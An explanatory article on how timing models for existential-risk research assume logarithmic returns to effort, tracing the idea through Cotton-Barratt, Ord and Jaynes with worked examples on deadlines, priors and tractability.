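# Logarithmic returns to research effort in models of when to work on existential risk

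## What do timing models assume about research effort and success?

An existential risk is a threat that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Some of these risks, such as an artificial intelligence (AI) system that escapes human control, may be years or decades away, so people who want to reduce them have to decide when to do the work. They can fund research now, or they can save money and train researchers so that more research happens nearer the danger. Timing models describe this choice with simple mathematics. They usually assume that a problem must be solved before an unknown date, that work on it accumulates over the years, and that the chance of solving it in time depends on the total work done.

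The modeller then has to choose how the chance of success depends on the total research effort. A common choice is logarithmic returns, where every doubling of the total adds the same amount to the chance of success. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 years of research then helps as much as going from 4,000 to 8,000, although the second step takes four times the work.

### The parts of a timing model

Cumulative effort, x, is all the work that anyone has done on the problem up to a given date, conveniently measured in researcher-years. Difficulty, D, is the cumulative effort at which researchers solve the problem. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt defined it as a threshold, so that work achieves nothing until it reaches D, at which point the problem is completely solved. He granted that there are different kinds of effort and that researchers can be lucky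 or unlucky, but he expected these complications to change the results little. The definition suits problems that need solving only once, such as settling the Goldbach conjecture or designing an economical fusion reactor. It suits a task like giving every child a laptop much less well, because planners can estimate the cost fairly accurately beforehand.

Planners are uncertain about D, so the chance of success they assign rises gradually with effort. If they knew D, it would jump from zero to one when cumulative effort reached D. The returns curve, F(x), is the probability that researchers have solved the problem once cumulative effort reaches x, which is the probability that D is no greater than x. The marginal chance, f(x), is the slope of this curve, or the extra probability of success from one more unit of effort when the total is x. One more researcher-year changes the outcome only if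 D lies between the total without that year and the total with it, and f(x) is the probability that it does.

Suppose researchers have spent 500 researcher-years on a problem without solving it, and each further doubling of the total adds ten percentage points to the chance of success.

| Cumulative effort (researcher-years) | Chance of a solution | Chance that one more researcher-year makes the difference |
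|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | about 1 in 3,500 |
| 1,000 | 10% | about 1 in 6,900 |
| 2,000 | 20% | about 1 in 14,000 |
| 4,000 | 30% | about 1 in 28,000 |
| 8,000 | 40% | about 1 in 55,000 |

In the example, each doubling of total research effort adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a solution and halves the chance added by one more researcher-year. If x is the number of researcher-years, the chance of a solution is F(x) = 0.10 × log₂(x/500), and its slope is f(x) = 0.10/(x ln 2), or roughly 0.144/x. The marginal chance is therefore proportional to 1/x, which is the most useful form of the logarithmic rule. The rule can hold only over a limited range because a probability cannot exceed 100%, which the curve in the example would reach at 512,000 researcher-years.

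The curve also assumes that the problem has a solution. When a reader of the 2014 post raised this, Cotton-Barratt replied that anyone in doubt can multiply the value of the work by the probability that a solution exists.

The deadline is the date by which the solution has to be ready, for example the arrival of an AI system that could cause a catastrophe. An extra researcher-year may determine whether a solution is found in time, and a solution found after the deadline is worth nothing. A companion post, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014), considers problems without such a deadline, such as fusion, where a solution would bring benefits every year and someone will probably find one eventually. Extra work on these problems today is valuable mostly because it makes the solution arrive sooner.

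The last factor is relevance, which is how useful a unit of work done now is compared with a unit done just before the deadline. Research on the safety of a kind of AI system that engineers later abandon has low relevance. A relevance of 0.2 means that five researcher-years now achieve as much as one at the end. Modellers can account for this by adding only 0.2 to the total, x, for each researcher-year of relevance 0.2.

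### Two meanings of "earlier"

Advice to "work earlier" can mean doing work at an earlier date. It can also mean aiming work at early-deadline scenarios, in which the solution is needed soon, rather than late-deadline scenarios, in which much more work will have accumulated by the deadline. In the abstract of *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) recommended both in a single sentence, all else being equal, and readers can easily confuse them.

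Work done now can be aimed at either an early or a late arrival of AI. If someone begins a doctorate or starts a new research field this year, most of the benefit will come only if AI arrives late. Someone who spends the same year on methods for containing AI systems of the kind that companies already build is preparing for a much earlier arrival. When Cotton-Barratt announced his report on the forum LessWrong, he gave containment as one example of work aimed at an early arrival, along with studying the designs most likely to produce AI and collecting good data on human values. He added that all of these might turn out to be useless.

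The two choices are linked because nobody can work towards an early deadline once it has passed. Many people will be able to prepare for dangers that come late, as Cotton-Barratt pointed out, but only people working now can prepare for those that come soon.

With a single known deadline, diminishing returns alone are no reason to work sooner. Suppose the deadline is ten years away and the total by then will otherwise be 1,000 researcher-years. An additional year of work raises the total to 1,001 whether someone does it in the first year or the ninth, so the chance of success is the same. Someone who starts early gets the easy discoveries but leaves harder ones to everybody else. The date of the work matters only if it affects how relevant the work is, or if early work changes how much others do later, for instance by drawing new people into the field. An uncertain deadline favours earlier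 work, because work done today counts whenever the deadline falls, while work done in twenty years counts only if the deadline is late.

### Where the assumption came from

The discussion began with Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), which argued mostly for delay and did not include a returns curve. Ord started from what he called nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing the form of a distant threat. Because of it, specific research done far ahead may address the wrong risk, take the wrong approach, or duplicate what others would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that such research was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. He also gave four reasons to use labour soon. Course setting, which changes the direction of the whole effort, is more valuable the sooner it happens. So is self-improvement, such as education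 or a better-run organisation. Growth can turn one early hour of recruiting into perhaps a hundred later hours of work. Some research also has serial depth, meaning a long chain of steps that must be done in order, although Ord was least sure how much this mattered. He concluded that the coming decade should go mainly to course setting, self-improvement and growth, with most direct research on particular risks left for the decades after.

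That conclusion relied on a distant deadline. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he described most of the risk as 25 to 35 years away. He discussed the considerations qualitatively and asked for quantitative models.

Cotton-Barratt supplied the curve in the same year, for a different purpose. In a series of posts, he considered how much money society should put into research when nobody knows how hard the problem is. He mainly argued that people who cannot tell the difficulty even to within a factor of ten should expect roughly logarithmic returns. In his overview of the series, *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (2014), he called the models for single problems crude and a starting point for quick estimates. He separately claimed that whole research fields show logarithmic returns after the fact. The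 philosopher Nicholas Rescher had argued for such a law in science in 1978, but Cotton-Barratt wrote that he learned of Rescher's work only after reaching the same prediction on his own.

The 2015 report combined this curve with an uncertain deadline. Ord accepted its argument in a postscript to his article as "a major additional reason in favour of early object-level work". The argument assumes that people do not know when the risk will arrive, that extra labour brings diminishing returns, and that the amount of labour per year is likely to grow. If the risk arrives early, less work will have gone into preventing it, so each unit of work will have made more difference. Direct research now is therefore a hedge against a deadline that comes sooner than expected. Cotton-Barratt went further and suggested that work aimed at an early arrival of AI might be getting too little attention, even though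 he thought an early arrival unlikely.

Expectations about the deadline have since changed, but people still debate the same trade-off. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) put his median date for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. He recommended that governments, academics and civil society give early scenarios more weight than their probabilities alone would justify, partly because AI safety is likely to be more neglected now than later. He suspected that specialists in the field already do this strongly, perhaps too strongly. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, separates the probability of a scenario from the "leverage" of work aimed at it, meaning the work's expected impact if that scenario occurs. It accepts that an early deadline makes work more neglected, but argues that a later one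 gives people time to build up resources and understand the problem better. It also argues that the balance differs between researchers who can start at once and funders with large sums to spend. Diminishing returns are therefore one of several factors in leverage.

### Why a timing model needs a returns curve

In the appendix to the 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt cautioned that his models relied quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns, and that their conclusions could change substantially if returns diminished at a different rate. The invented problem above shows why the rate matters.

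Suppose a field's cumulative research effort is 500 researcher-years today and doubles every decade. The total will be 1,000 by a deadline ten years away, or 8,000 by one forty years away. Suppose also that the early deadline has a 20% probability and the late one 80%, and that an extra researcher-year today is equally relevant to either. With logarithmic returns, the extra year is eight times as likely to make the difference before the early deadline, because it joins a total one-eighth the size. Since the early deadline is a quarter as likely, work aimed at it is worth twice as much as work aimed at the late one. If we change only the returns assumption, to linear returns, each researcher-year adds the same chance of success however many others there are, and work aimed at the late deadline is worth four times as much.

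The curve also affects when to do work that would help under either deadline. A researcher-year can be spent now or held back until just before the late deadline, in which case it is lost if the early deadline turns out to be the real one. At equal relevance, the year spent now is worth three times as much as the year held back under logarithmic returns, but only 1.25 times as much under linear returns. Nearsightedness favours waiting, because it makes work done now less relevant. If Ord's guess of one tenth for that relevance applied to both deadlines, waiting would be better on either curve. But a near deadline is easier to see than a far one, so work done now may be more relevant to the early deadline. If its relevance is one half for the early deadline and one tenth for the late one, spending the year now is slightly better than waiting under logarithmic returns, while waiting is more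 than four times as good under linear returns.

The result depends as much on the forecast of other people's work as on the returns curve. If the field in the example added 50 researcher-years annually and never grew, the total would still be 1,000 after ten years, but 2,500 instead of 8,000 after forty. Under logarithmic returns, an extra year of work would then be two and a half times as likely to make the difference before the early deadline as before the late one, rather than eight times. With the late deadline four times as likely as the early one, work aimed at the late deadline would be the better choice.

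## How does uncertainty about difficulty produce logarithmic returns?

Logarithmic returns follow from the belief that a problem's difficulty is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude (factor of ten) between a lower and an upper bound. For example, if the difficulty could be anything from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years, there is a one-third chance that it lies in each of the ranges 100 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, and 10,000 to 100,000. Statisticians call this belief a log-uniform prior, where a prior is what someone believes before seeing the evidence.

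Cotton-Barratt proposed this prior as a simple approximation. As a rough test of whether a problem's difficulty is uncertain enough to use it, he suggested that no tenfold range of difficulties should hold more than 30% of the probability. The planners in the example put 33% in each tenfold range, so they are very slightly too certain to pass.

### From a step to a curve

When the difficulty is known, the returns curve has a single step. If planners instead think the difficulty is equally likely to be 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 researcher-years, the curve has three steps, each 33 percentage points high.

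If the planners consider thirty possible difficulties, each about 26% greater than the one before, with the last at 100,000, the staircase has thirty steps of 3.3 points. Each doubling of effort, wherever it starts, passes about three steps and so adds about ten points. As the planners consider more possible difficulties, the staircase approaches a smooth logarithmic curve.

With a for the lower bound, b for the upper bound and ln for the natural logarithm, the curve between the bounds is

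F(x) = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a).

The denominator is the width of the whole range on a logarithmic scale, and the numerator is the part that the work has covered. In the example, the width is ln(1,000), or about 6.9. At 1,000 researcher-years, the work has covered one of the three orders of magnitude, so the chance of a solution is 33%, and at 10,000 it is 67%. A doubling adds ln(2)/6.9, or about ten percentage points, the same as in the staircase. Cotton-Barratt called this the box model because the belief forms a rectangle when plotted with difficulty on a logarithmic scale.

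The marginal chance is the slope of the curve:

f(x) = 1 / (x ln(b/a)).

The x is in the denominator because a researcher-year is a smaller proportional increase when the total is larger. At 1,000 researcher-years, one more raises the total by 0.1% and has about a 1 in 6,900 chance of determining whether the problem is solved. At 10,000, one more raises the total by 0.01% and the chance falls to about 1 in 69,000, so the extra year is worth a tenth as much.

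This result depends on how the planners' uncertainty is distributed. If they spread their belief evenly over researcher-years instead of orders of magnitude, they would put 90% of the probability above 10,000 researcher-years and less than 1% below 1,000. Every researcher-year between the bounds would have the same chance of making the difference, about 1 in 100,000, so returns would be linear.

The box model also leads to a different conclusion than a single best guess would. Consider a campaign that would raise the total from 8,000 to 12,000 researcher-years. Someone who took the difficulty to be exactly 10,000 would be certain that the campaign would succeed, while someone who took it to be 20,000 would expect it to achieve nothing. Under the box model, the campaign has a 5.9% chance of turning failure into success. The right best guess is also unclear, because the median difficulty in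 the example is about 3,200 researcher-years, while the hardest cases pull the average up to about 14,500.

### Updating after failure

Researchers can usually tell when they have solved a problem, so work without success is evidence about its difficulty. If they have spent z researcher-years and failed, D must be greater than z. In the simplest update, planners discard the part of the box below z and scale up the rest until it again adds up to 100%. The chance that one more unit of work succeeds is then

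1 / (z ln(b/z)).

After 1,000 unsuccessful researcher-years, the planners in the example rule out a third of their original probability and scale up the rest by half. One more researcher-year therefore has a 0.022% chance of success, up from 0.014% before the update. Returns are still logarithmic, but over the shorter range from 1,000 to 100,000, so each doubling of effort now adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success instead of ten.

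| Cumulative effort (researcher-years) | Original chance of a solution by this point | Chance from one more researcher-year, before any update | The same chance after failure up to this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 1 in 690 | 1 in 690 |
| 1,000 | 33% | 1 in 6,900 | 1 in 4,600 |
| 10,000 | 67% | 1 in 69,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 36,800 | 86% | 1 in 254,000 | 1 in 36,800 |
| 90,000 | 98% | 1 in 622,000 | 1 in 9,500 |

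If all earlier work has failed, the chance that the next researcher-year succeeds falls until about 36,800 researcher-years and then rises. As work accumulates, each new researcher-year is a smaller proportional increase in the total, which lowers the chance, but the range of difficulties still possible also shrinks, which raises it. The two effects balance when ln(b/z) = 1, so the turning point is z = b/e. Near the upper bound, the shrinking range has the larger effect, and the next researcher-year is slightly more likely to succeed after 90,000 unsuccessful ones than after 3,000.

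This rise comes from the assumed upper bound. The planners began certain that 100,000 researcher-years would be enough, so the formula makes them increasingly confident that success is near as they approach that total. Real researchers who had failed after 90,000 researcher-years would probably conclude that they had set the bound too low. Under a Pareto prior, which has no upper bound, the chance keeps falling in proportion to 1/z.

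Doubt about whether the problem has a solution can also remove the rise. In the LessWrong discussion of his post for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt wrote that the box model makes it fairly simple to update this doubt after failure, though he thought people hardly needed to do so in practice. If planners initially give their problem a 50% chance of being solvable, 1,000 unsuccessful researcher-years reduce that to 40%, and 10,000 reduce it to 25%. In this example, if the initial chance that the problem is unsolvable is at least 13%, the chance that one more researcher-year solves it keeps falling until effort reaches the upper bound.

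Researchers sometimes learn more than just that they have failed. Cotton-Barratt noted that even people with little idea of how hard fusion is can be nearly certain that an extra $100 spent today will not solve it today. This matters less than it seems, because the extra money also adds to the total that researchers will have spent by the time success is more plausible, years later.

The same point applies to a problem with a deadline. Suppose researchers have spent 1,000 researcher-years without success and will have spent 8,000 by the deadline. An extra researcher-year today changes the outcome if the difficulty lies just above 8,000. The chance of this is 1/(8,000 × ln(100)), or about 1 in 37,000, compared with a 1 in 4,600 chance of immediate success. Based on what planners know today, this chance is always proportional to 1/x, where x is the total expected by the deadline. The chance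 increases after 36,800 only if planners update their beliefs after reaching that total and still failing, so the increase does not affect how they would compare possible deadlines today.

Cutting off the lower part of the box treats all unsuccessful work alike. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who can spend resources to think up new approaches, each of which is either valid or flawed. Effort on a valid approach brings success at a random time, sooner on average for easy problems than for hard ones. When an approach fails, the solver cannot tell whether the approach was flawed or the problem is hard. The best strategy is to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones, whereas a solver who knew the difficulty would never return to an abandoned approach. In this model, the value of another year of work depends on which approach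 it goes to, which a single total of past effort does not show.

### Why the width of the range matters little

Planners may find it hard to choose the bounds a and b, but large errors in them have only a modest effect on the marginal chance, because the formula uses the logarithm of their ratio. Raising the upper bound from 100,000 to 100 million researcher-years would widen the range from three orders of magnitude to six. Each doubling would then add five percentage points instead of ten, and the marginal chance at any given total would halve. By comparison, a tenfold error in the amount of work already done changes the marginal chance by a factor of ten.

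The effect is slightly larger after failure, because the planners have ruled out the lower part of the range of possible difficulties. After 1,000 unsuccessful researcher-years, raising the upper bound a thousandfold, from 100,000 to 100 million, reduces the chance of success from one more researcher-year by a factor of only 2.5.

If the planners knew that the difficulty lay between 900 and 1,100 researcher-years, adding one researcher-year to a total of 1,000 would have a 0.5% chance of deciding whether the problem is solved. That is 34 times the chance with the original range, but planners with such precise knowledge would not need a prior designed for ignorance.

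When planners compare deadlines for the same problem, the width of the box cancels out. A deadline at 1,000 researcher-years has the same eightfold advantage over one at 8,000 whether the box spans three orders of magnitude or six. Both totals must lie inside the box, because the model gives extra work no value outside it. The width matters more when funders compare different problems.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

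Funders often compare problems by their importance (how much good a solution would do), tractability (how readily they yield to more work) and neglectedness (how little work they already get). According to *ITN framework*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Holden Karnofsky developed this approach around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy. The entry credits Cotton-Barratt with working out the quantitative version in late 2014.

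Cotton-Barratt derived this by asking whether a sole funder should spend an extra dollar on research now, or invest it and spend it on the same research a year later. By the end of the second year, total research is the same either way. Waiting earns a year's interest, while spending now gives a small chance of having the solution a year sooner. If that chance is k/z and the benefit of having the solution for a year is V, spending now is worth kV/z. These terms match the framework's scale (V), neglectedness (1/z) and tractability (k). Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the framework and took the match as some evidence in its favour.

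Under the box model, tractability is

k = θp / ln(b/z),

where p is the chance of a solution by the time effort reaches b, and θ is a correction for cases in which the box fits badly. If a funder thinks there is an even chance of a solution before total effort has grown a thousandfold, and θ is 1, then k is about 1/14. A two-thirds chance before it has grown a hundredfold gives about 1/7. These beliefs sound very different, but they change the value of research only by a factor of two. At an interest rate of 3%, a funder with the first belief should keep spending until the total is a little over twice the annual benefit of a solution, and a funder with the second should spend twice as much.

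Cotton-Barratt also adapted the model to a problem that many others are funding. If cumulative effort grows by the same percentage every year, each doubling takes equally long, so in the box model the solution is equally likely to arrive in any future year until effort reaches b. If the planners in the running example have reached 1,000 researcher-years and the total doubles every decade, they will reach 100,000 in 66 years, with about a 1.5% chance of finding the solution in each of those years. An extra dollar is then worth roughly Vp/(R ln(b/z)), where R is current annual spending.

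For fusion, he assumed annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending had grown a hundredfold. This gave an expected social benefit of $22 per dollar. If total spending had to grow ten-thousandfold to reach a 50% chance, the benefit would still be $11 per dollar. He offered these figures as a rough first calculation, which suggested that society may be spending too little on fusion and that someone should do a more careful calculation.

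Cotton-Barratt thought this part of tractability would rarely change the answer by more than about a factor of ten, because the required effort enters only through a logarithm. He concluded that tractability may matter less than scale or neglectedness. The other two terms, p and θ, can still make tractability almost zero. For example, p is close to zero for a perpetual motion machine, and θ is close to zero for sending people to other stars because effort so far is well below the level at which success becomes possible.

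### The hundredfold range

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses a version of tractability that is easier to estimate. Its *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines "solvability" as the fraction of the remaining problem that people would expect to solve by doubling the effort devoted to it. A 10% chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. The scoring table for solvability runs from 0.01% to 100%, a ten-thousandfold range. The table for annual spending covers a millionfold range, and 80,000 Hours illustrates a large gap with global health, which receives about $300 billion a year, and factory farming, which receives less than $100 million.

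In a May 2022 EA Forum post, Thomas Kwa argued that, under certain assumptions, most problems fall within a hundredfold range of tractability. His starting point was a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of effort. If a problem were ten times less tractable, it would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, to reach the same 10% chance. Most solvable problems should be more tractable than that. A problem ten times more tractable than the first would be solved by a single doubling, and few important, neglected problems are that easy. The chance of solving a problem with one doubling therefore ranges from about 1% to 100% for most problems. 80,000 Hours used similar figures when it adopted the doubling definition, with 1% for a problem where progress is slow and 10% to 100% where it is easy.

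The box model supports the lower end of this range. If a problem is certain to be solved somewhere inside the box, a 1% chance per doubling requires a box about 30 orders of magnitude wide, and a 0.01% chance requires about 3,000. No one is that uncertain about how many researcher-years a problem will take. So a very low score must mean that the problem is probably unsolvable, or that current effort is outside the range where success is plausible.

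The argument assumes logarithmic returns, so it cannot be evidence for them. Suppose a charity wants to give laptops to a billion children, and each laptop costs the same. After a million laptops, doubling the total reaches another 0.1% of the children, while after 100 million it reaches another 10%. Tractability has risen a hundredfold, although each dollar still buys the same number of laptops. The EA Forum entry accordingly describes the three-factor framework as suited to diminishing returns, especially logarithmic ones. It adds that William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder replaced neglectedness with a factor called leverage so that their framework could also handle constant and increasing returns.

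The argument also assumes that the next doubling starts from a level of effort at which success is plausible. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine against it. Developing a vaccine and delivering it to billions of people would cost far more than $2 million. Raising total spending from $1 million to $2 million therefore could not have solved the problem, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might well have. People knew enough about the cost of vaccination to rule out success from the first doubling, even though the problem as a whole was highly tractable.

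## Is it reasonable to spread belief evenly across orders of magnitude?

Two arguments support the log-uniform prior. The first starts from complete ignorance of a problem's difficulty and yields an exact formula. The second yields an approximation, but from the more realistic assumption that nobody knows the difficulty to within a factor of ten.

### The argument from complete ignorance

In *Prior Probabilities*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes (1968) asked what someone should believe about a quantity when they know nothing about its scale. He began with the rule that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. In one of his examples, two observers estimate how often an event happens, but their watches run at different speeds, so they get different numbers for the same rate. If neither knows anything about the time scale, they have the same information, so their beliefs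 should follow the same formula even though their units differ, and only one formula meets this condition.

The same reasoning applies to difficulty, D. Suppose one planner measures D in researcher-years and another in researcher-months, so the second planner's numbers are 12 times larger. Let p(D) be the first planner's probability density per researcher-year. If the second planner uses the same function for researcher-months, their beliefs agree only if p(D) = 12 p(12D). The same must hold for any other change of unit, so p(D) = c p(cD) for every positive c. Setting D = 1 gives p(c) = p(1)/c. The density is therefore proportional to 1/D, which gives every tenfold range the same weight.

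The same result holds if solutions arrive at random, at some average rate per researcher-year, instead of at a fixed threshold, as long as planners are ignorant of the rate in Jaynes's sense. Averaging over all possible rates still gives a probability density proportional to 1/D, where D is the effort needed. If planners knew the rate, a single tenfold range of effort could hold 70% of the probability, which is far too concentrated for logarithmic returns.

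The argument for an even spread depends on the claim that a problem ten times harder would look exactly the same to the planners. A change of units doesn't establish this, since someone who is sure that a problem will take about 1,000 researcher-years can call it 12,000 researcher-months without changing their mind. As Jaynes put it, if a change of scale makes the problem appear different, the person was not completely ignorant. Real planners are never that ignorant, since they know roughly what a doctoral student can finish in four years and how many people have already tried. Jaynes accepted that complete ignorance is an idealisation, but he thought that rejecting it for that reason was like rejecting Euclidean geometry because physical points do not exist.

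The statistician Harold Jeffreys had already proposed the same density because it keeps its form when a power of D replaces D. This is useful for research, where doubling the staff may not double the progress. If effective effort grows as the square root of labour, returns that are logarithmic in effective effort are also logarithmic in labour, but doubling labour adds half as much as doubling effective effort. Jaynes thought Jeffreys had the right formula but an incomplete reason for it, because the rule applies only to quantities that set a scale, and many positive quantities do not.

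Cotton-Barratt drew a weaker conclusion from scale invariance, that the density follows a power law proportional to 1/D^(1+α) for some α. Jaynes's result is the case where α is zero. Other values are also allowed if planners require only that the relative odds of neighbouring ranges be the same at every scale. With α = 0.3, for example, each tenfold range is half as likely as the one below it. An extra researcher-year is then 15 times as likely to make the difference at a total of 1,000 as at 8,000, compared with eight times under logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt saw no way to work out α by reasoning alone and hoped to estimate it from problems already solved. Logarithmic returns therefore need the extra assumption that planners do not consider either easier or harder problems more likely.

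### Where the bounds come from

The density 1/D cannot be anyone's complete belief, because it gives the same positive probability to each of infinitely many tenfold ranges, so the total is infinite rather than one. If the work done so far has failed, that rules out the ranges below that amount of work but leaves infinitely many above it, so the planners still cannot calculate the chance that the next doubling succeeds.

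Jaynes replied that no earthly problem stays the same when its scale changes from that of an atom to that of the galaxy. The argument applies only over the range where people are ignorant, and they have to use what they know to set the ends of that range. For a research problem, the lower bound might come from the short attempts that have already failed, and the upper bound from the largest effort the planners think a solution could require.

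He also suggested starting with 1/D, adding whatever facts are available, and choosing the distribution that assumes the least beyond them. If the only facts are a lower and an upper bound, this method gives exactly the box model. If planners instead know how much work has failed so far and expect a solution to take three more doublings on average, it gives a Pareto distribution with α of about 0.48. If they know the average and the spread of the difficulty on a logarithmic scale, it gives a bell curve on that scale. So two planners who both accept the argument from ignorance can still disagree about the returns curve because they know different things.

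### The argument from approximate flatness

The second argument does not require planners to be ignorant of the problem's scale. Cotton-Barratt kept his 30% limit on the belief placed in any tenfold range of difficulty. He also assumed that the planners' belief, plotted against the logarithm of difficulty, forms a fairly smooth curve with one peak. Such a curve cannot be very steep, so a short stretch of it is nearly flat, and returns over that stretch are nearly logarithmic. In his illustration, the box was never off by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

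A bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives a rough check of this claim. The narrowest such curve that passes the 30% test has a standard deviation of about 1.3 orders of magnitude. The curve's height stays within a factor of two of its peak across about three orders of magnitude, which agrees with Cotton-Barratt's estimate. The approximation gets worse away from the middle, as the earlier comparison between deadlines at 1,000 and 8,000 researcher-years shows.

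| Median difficulty (researcher-years) | How many times likelier an extra researcher-year is to make the difference at 1,000 than at 8,000 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 |
| 100,000 | 3.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 |
| Exactly logarithmic returns | 8 |

In the first section's example, the late deadline was four times as likely as the early one, so work aimed at the early deadline needed more than a fourfold advantage. It has that advantage if the median difficulty is 10,000 researcher-years, but not if it is 100,000. Planners who think the problem is probably far too hard to solve before either deadline should therefore give more weight to the late one than the logarithmic rule suggests. If their uncertainty is wider than this bell curve, the advantages move closer to eightfold.

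The 30% test is not enough unless belief is also spread smoothly. A planner who put 25% on each of four exact difficulties, each more than ten times the last, would pass the test, but their returns curve would have four large steps. Cotton-Barratt expected people's uncertainty to smooth out such steps, except when they have specific, distinct ideas about how someone might do the task. Their belief could then have several peaks.

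### Fixed costs, slow methods and impossible problems

Some problems combine an unknown part with a long routine part, such as testing a design once someone has found it. In Cotton-Barratt's example, the routine part has a difficulty of 1,000, so the total difficulty is at least 1,000 and the possible values may cluster just above that. Adding a fixed amount to the difficulty therefore breaks the logarithmic rule, although raising the difficulty to a power does not.

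Suppose the unknown part is spread evenly on a log scale from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years, and the routine part takes another 1,000. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 researcher-years adds 16 percentage points to the chance of success, while going from 32,000 to 64,000 adds 10. An extra researcher-year is 15 times as likely to make the difference at a total of 2,000 as at 16,000, and work that stops at 1,000 has no chance of success. Planners who know the size of the routine part can subtract it from every total, which makes the returns on the remaining work logarithmic again. They can ignore the routine part if the totals are many times larger.

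A slow but reliable method has the opposite effect. Cotton-Barratt imagined a repetitive way to solve the problem at a difficulty of 100,000, with some hope of a quicker one. Suppose that without the slow method the planners would use a box from 100 to 100 million, which puts half the probability above 100,000. The slow method moves that half to 100,000, creating a spike there. Below the spike, each doubling still adds five percentage points, but a campaign that raises the total from 90,000 to 100,000 has a 51% chance of turning failure into success. If the late deadline falls near such a spike, work aimed at it can be worth far more than work aimed at an early one. If both deadlines come well before the spike, the spike doesn't affect the comparison.

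The objection that the problem may be impossible matters less for deciding when to work on it. Planners can account for this by multiplying the value of the work by the probability that a solution exists. That probability is the same for every deadline, so it cancels out when they compare deadlines, though it still matters when they compare problems.

However, planners cannot get the probability from ignorance. Jaynes considered repeated trials of an experiment when nobody is even sure that it can succeed. Someone who starts in that state and sees only failures becomes almost certain that the success rate is zero. Planners who reasoned this way about research would treat every unsolved problem as hopeless after the first failed attempt. They need some reason to think that a solution exists, just as they need a reason for the bounds.

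Doubt about whether a problem can be solved also affects when to give up on it. A reader of the Global Priorities Project post on LessWrong imagined an engineer who thinks there is a 25% chance that a bridge design can meet its constraints, and who would lower this to less than 10% after a certain amount of failed work. To end up at 10%, the engineer must have thought that this much work had a two-thirds chance of success if the design was possible. An engineer who gave the work a lower chance of success should lower their estimate by less.

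### What researchers learn along the way

Researchers often know that they are far from a solution, which a record of failure alone does not show. This knowledge matters most for the earliest deadlines. In the first section's example, a field has done 500 researcher-years of work and faces a possible deadline at 1,000. If its researchers can see that the solution is at least another 500 researcher-years away, extra work aimed at that deadline is useless. Suppose instead that a solution within that distance would have shown visible signs nine times out of ten, and they see none. The early deadline's advantage over the one at 8,000 then falls from a factor of 8 to a factor of 0.8, which is a slight disadvantage.

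The earlier reply to this objection, that work done today also adds to later totals, holds for distant deadlines. If researchers have done 1,000 researcher-years and can see that they need at least 1,000 more, they should move the lower edge of the running example's box from 1,000 to 2,000. This raises the chance of making the difference at any later total by about 18%, and returns beyond 2,000 remain logarithmic.

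One way to model this knowledge is to split the problem into finding a clear path to a solution and doing the work that follows. *Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) uses a Pareto distribution for the time until researchers have a clear path to artificial general intelligence, rather than for the time until it arrives. If the distance to a solution is still unclear, researchers have not yet found that path, and all the later work remains. That work acts like the fixed cost in the previous section and lowers the chance of a very early solution.

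Partial progress can also be misleading. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that one sub-question may contain nearly all of the difficulty, in which case solving the others helps very little. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* gives the example of someone who works for a while on an algorithm's statistical properties and then finds it is too inflexible for realistic uses. Replacing the algorithm means rethinking the whole structure, so most of the earlier work is wasted. A researcher who measured progress by the finished parts would have thought the solution was closer than it was.

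In Wu's model, failure is difficult to interpret because the approach may be flawed or the problem may be hard. When a second approach fails, the solver thinks it more likely that the problem is hard. A hard problem would also explain why the first approach has not worked yet, so the probability that the first approach is valid rises while nobody is working on it. In one example, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid and the problem has a 50% chance of being hard. A hard problem would halve the speed of success. The solver spends 1.06 units of time on the first approach and the same on the second, then works on both for a short time before trying a third.

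What researchers learn from failed attempts therefore depends on how they divided their effort among approaches. Suppose, using Wu's formulas, that each approach has an even chance of being valid, the problem has an even chance of being hard, and a valid approach produces successes at an average rate of two per unit of effort on an easy problem or one on a hard problem. If four units of effort on a single approach have failed, that approach is almost certainly flawed, and the probability that the problem is hard is still about 50%. If four approaches have each failed after one unit, that probability rises to 68%. Before any work is done, the chance of success is about 50% with the single approach and 84% with the four. A returns curve based on total effort thus relies on an assumption about how researchers divide their work among approaches.

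Wu also considers the case in which "hard" means impossible, where the solver stops inventing new approaches after a certain number have failed. If "hard" only means slow to solve, the solver never stops, even if the problem would not have been worth starting had they known it was hard. After enough work, all the existing approaches look flawed, and failures on flawed approaches give no evidence about difficulty, so the solver's belief about the difficulty gradually returns to what it was at the start.

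The model does not produce logarithmic returns by itself. In the version with a continuous range of approaches, a solver who knows the difficulty and searches optimally has the same chance of success in every unit of time. Returns would be logarithmic only if the rate of success were uncertain over many orders of magnitude, and Wu allows just two levels of difficulty.

### The danger of a single best guess

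People sometimes argue that the world is not on track to solve a problem but that a focused extra push would be enough. Taken literally, this means the difficulty lies between the total effort without the push and the total with it, so the push is worth the full value of a solution. The campaign in the previous section had only a 5.9% chance of making the difference, though that may still justify the work if the problem is important enough.

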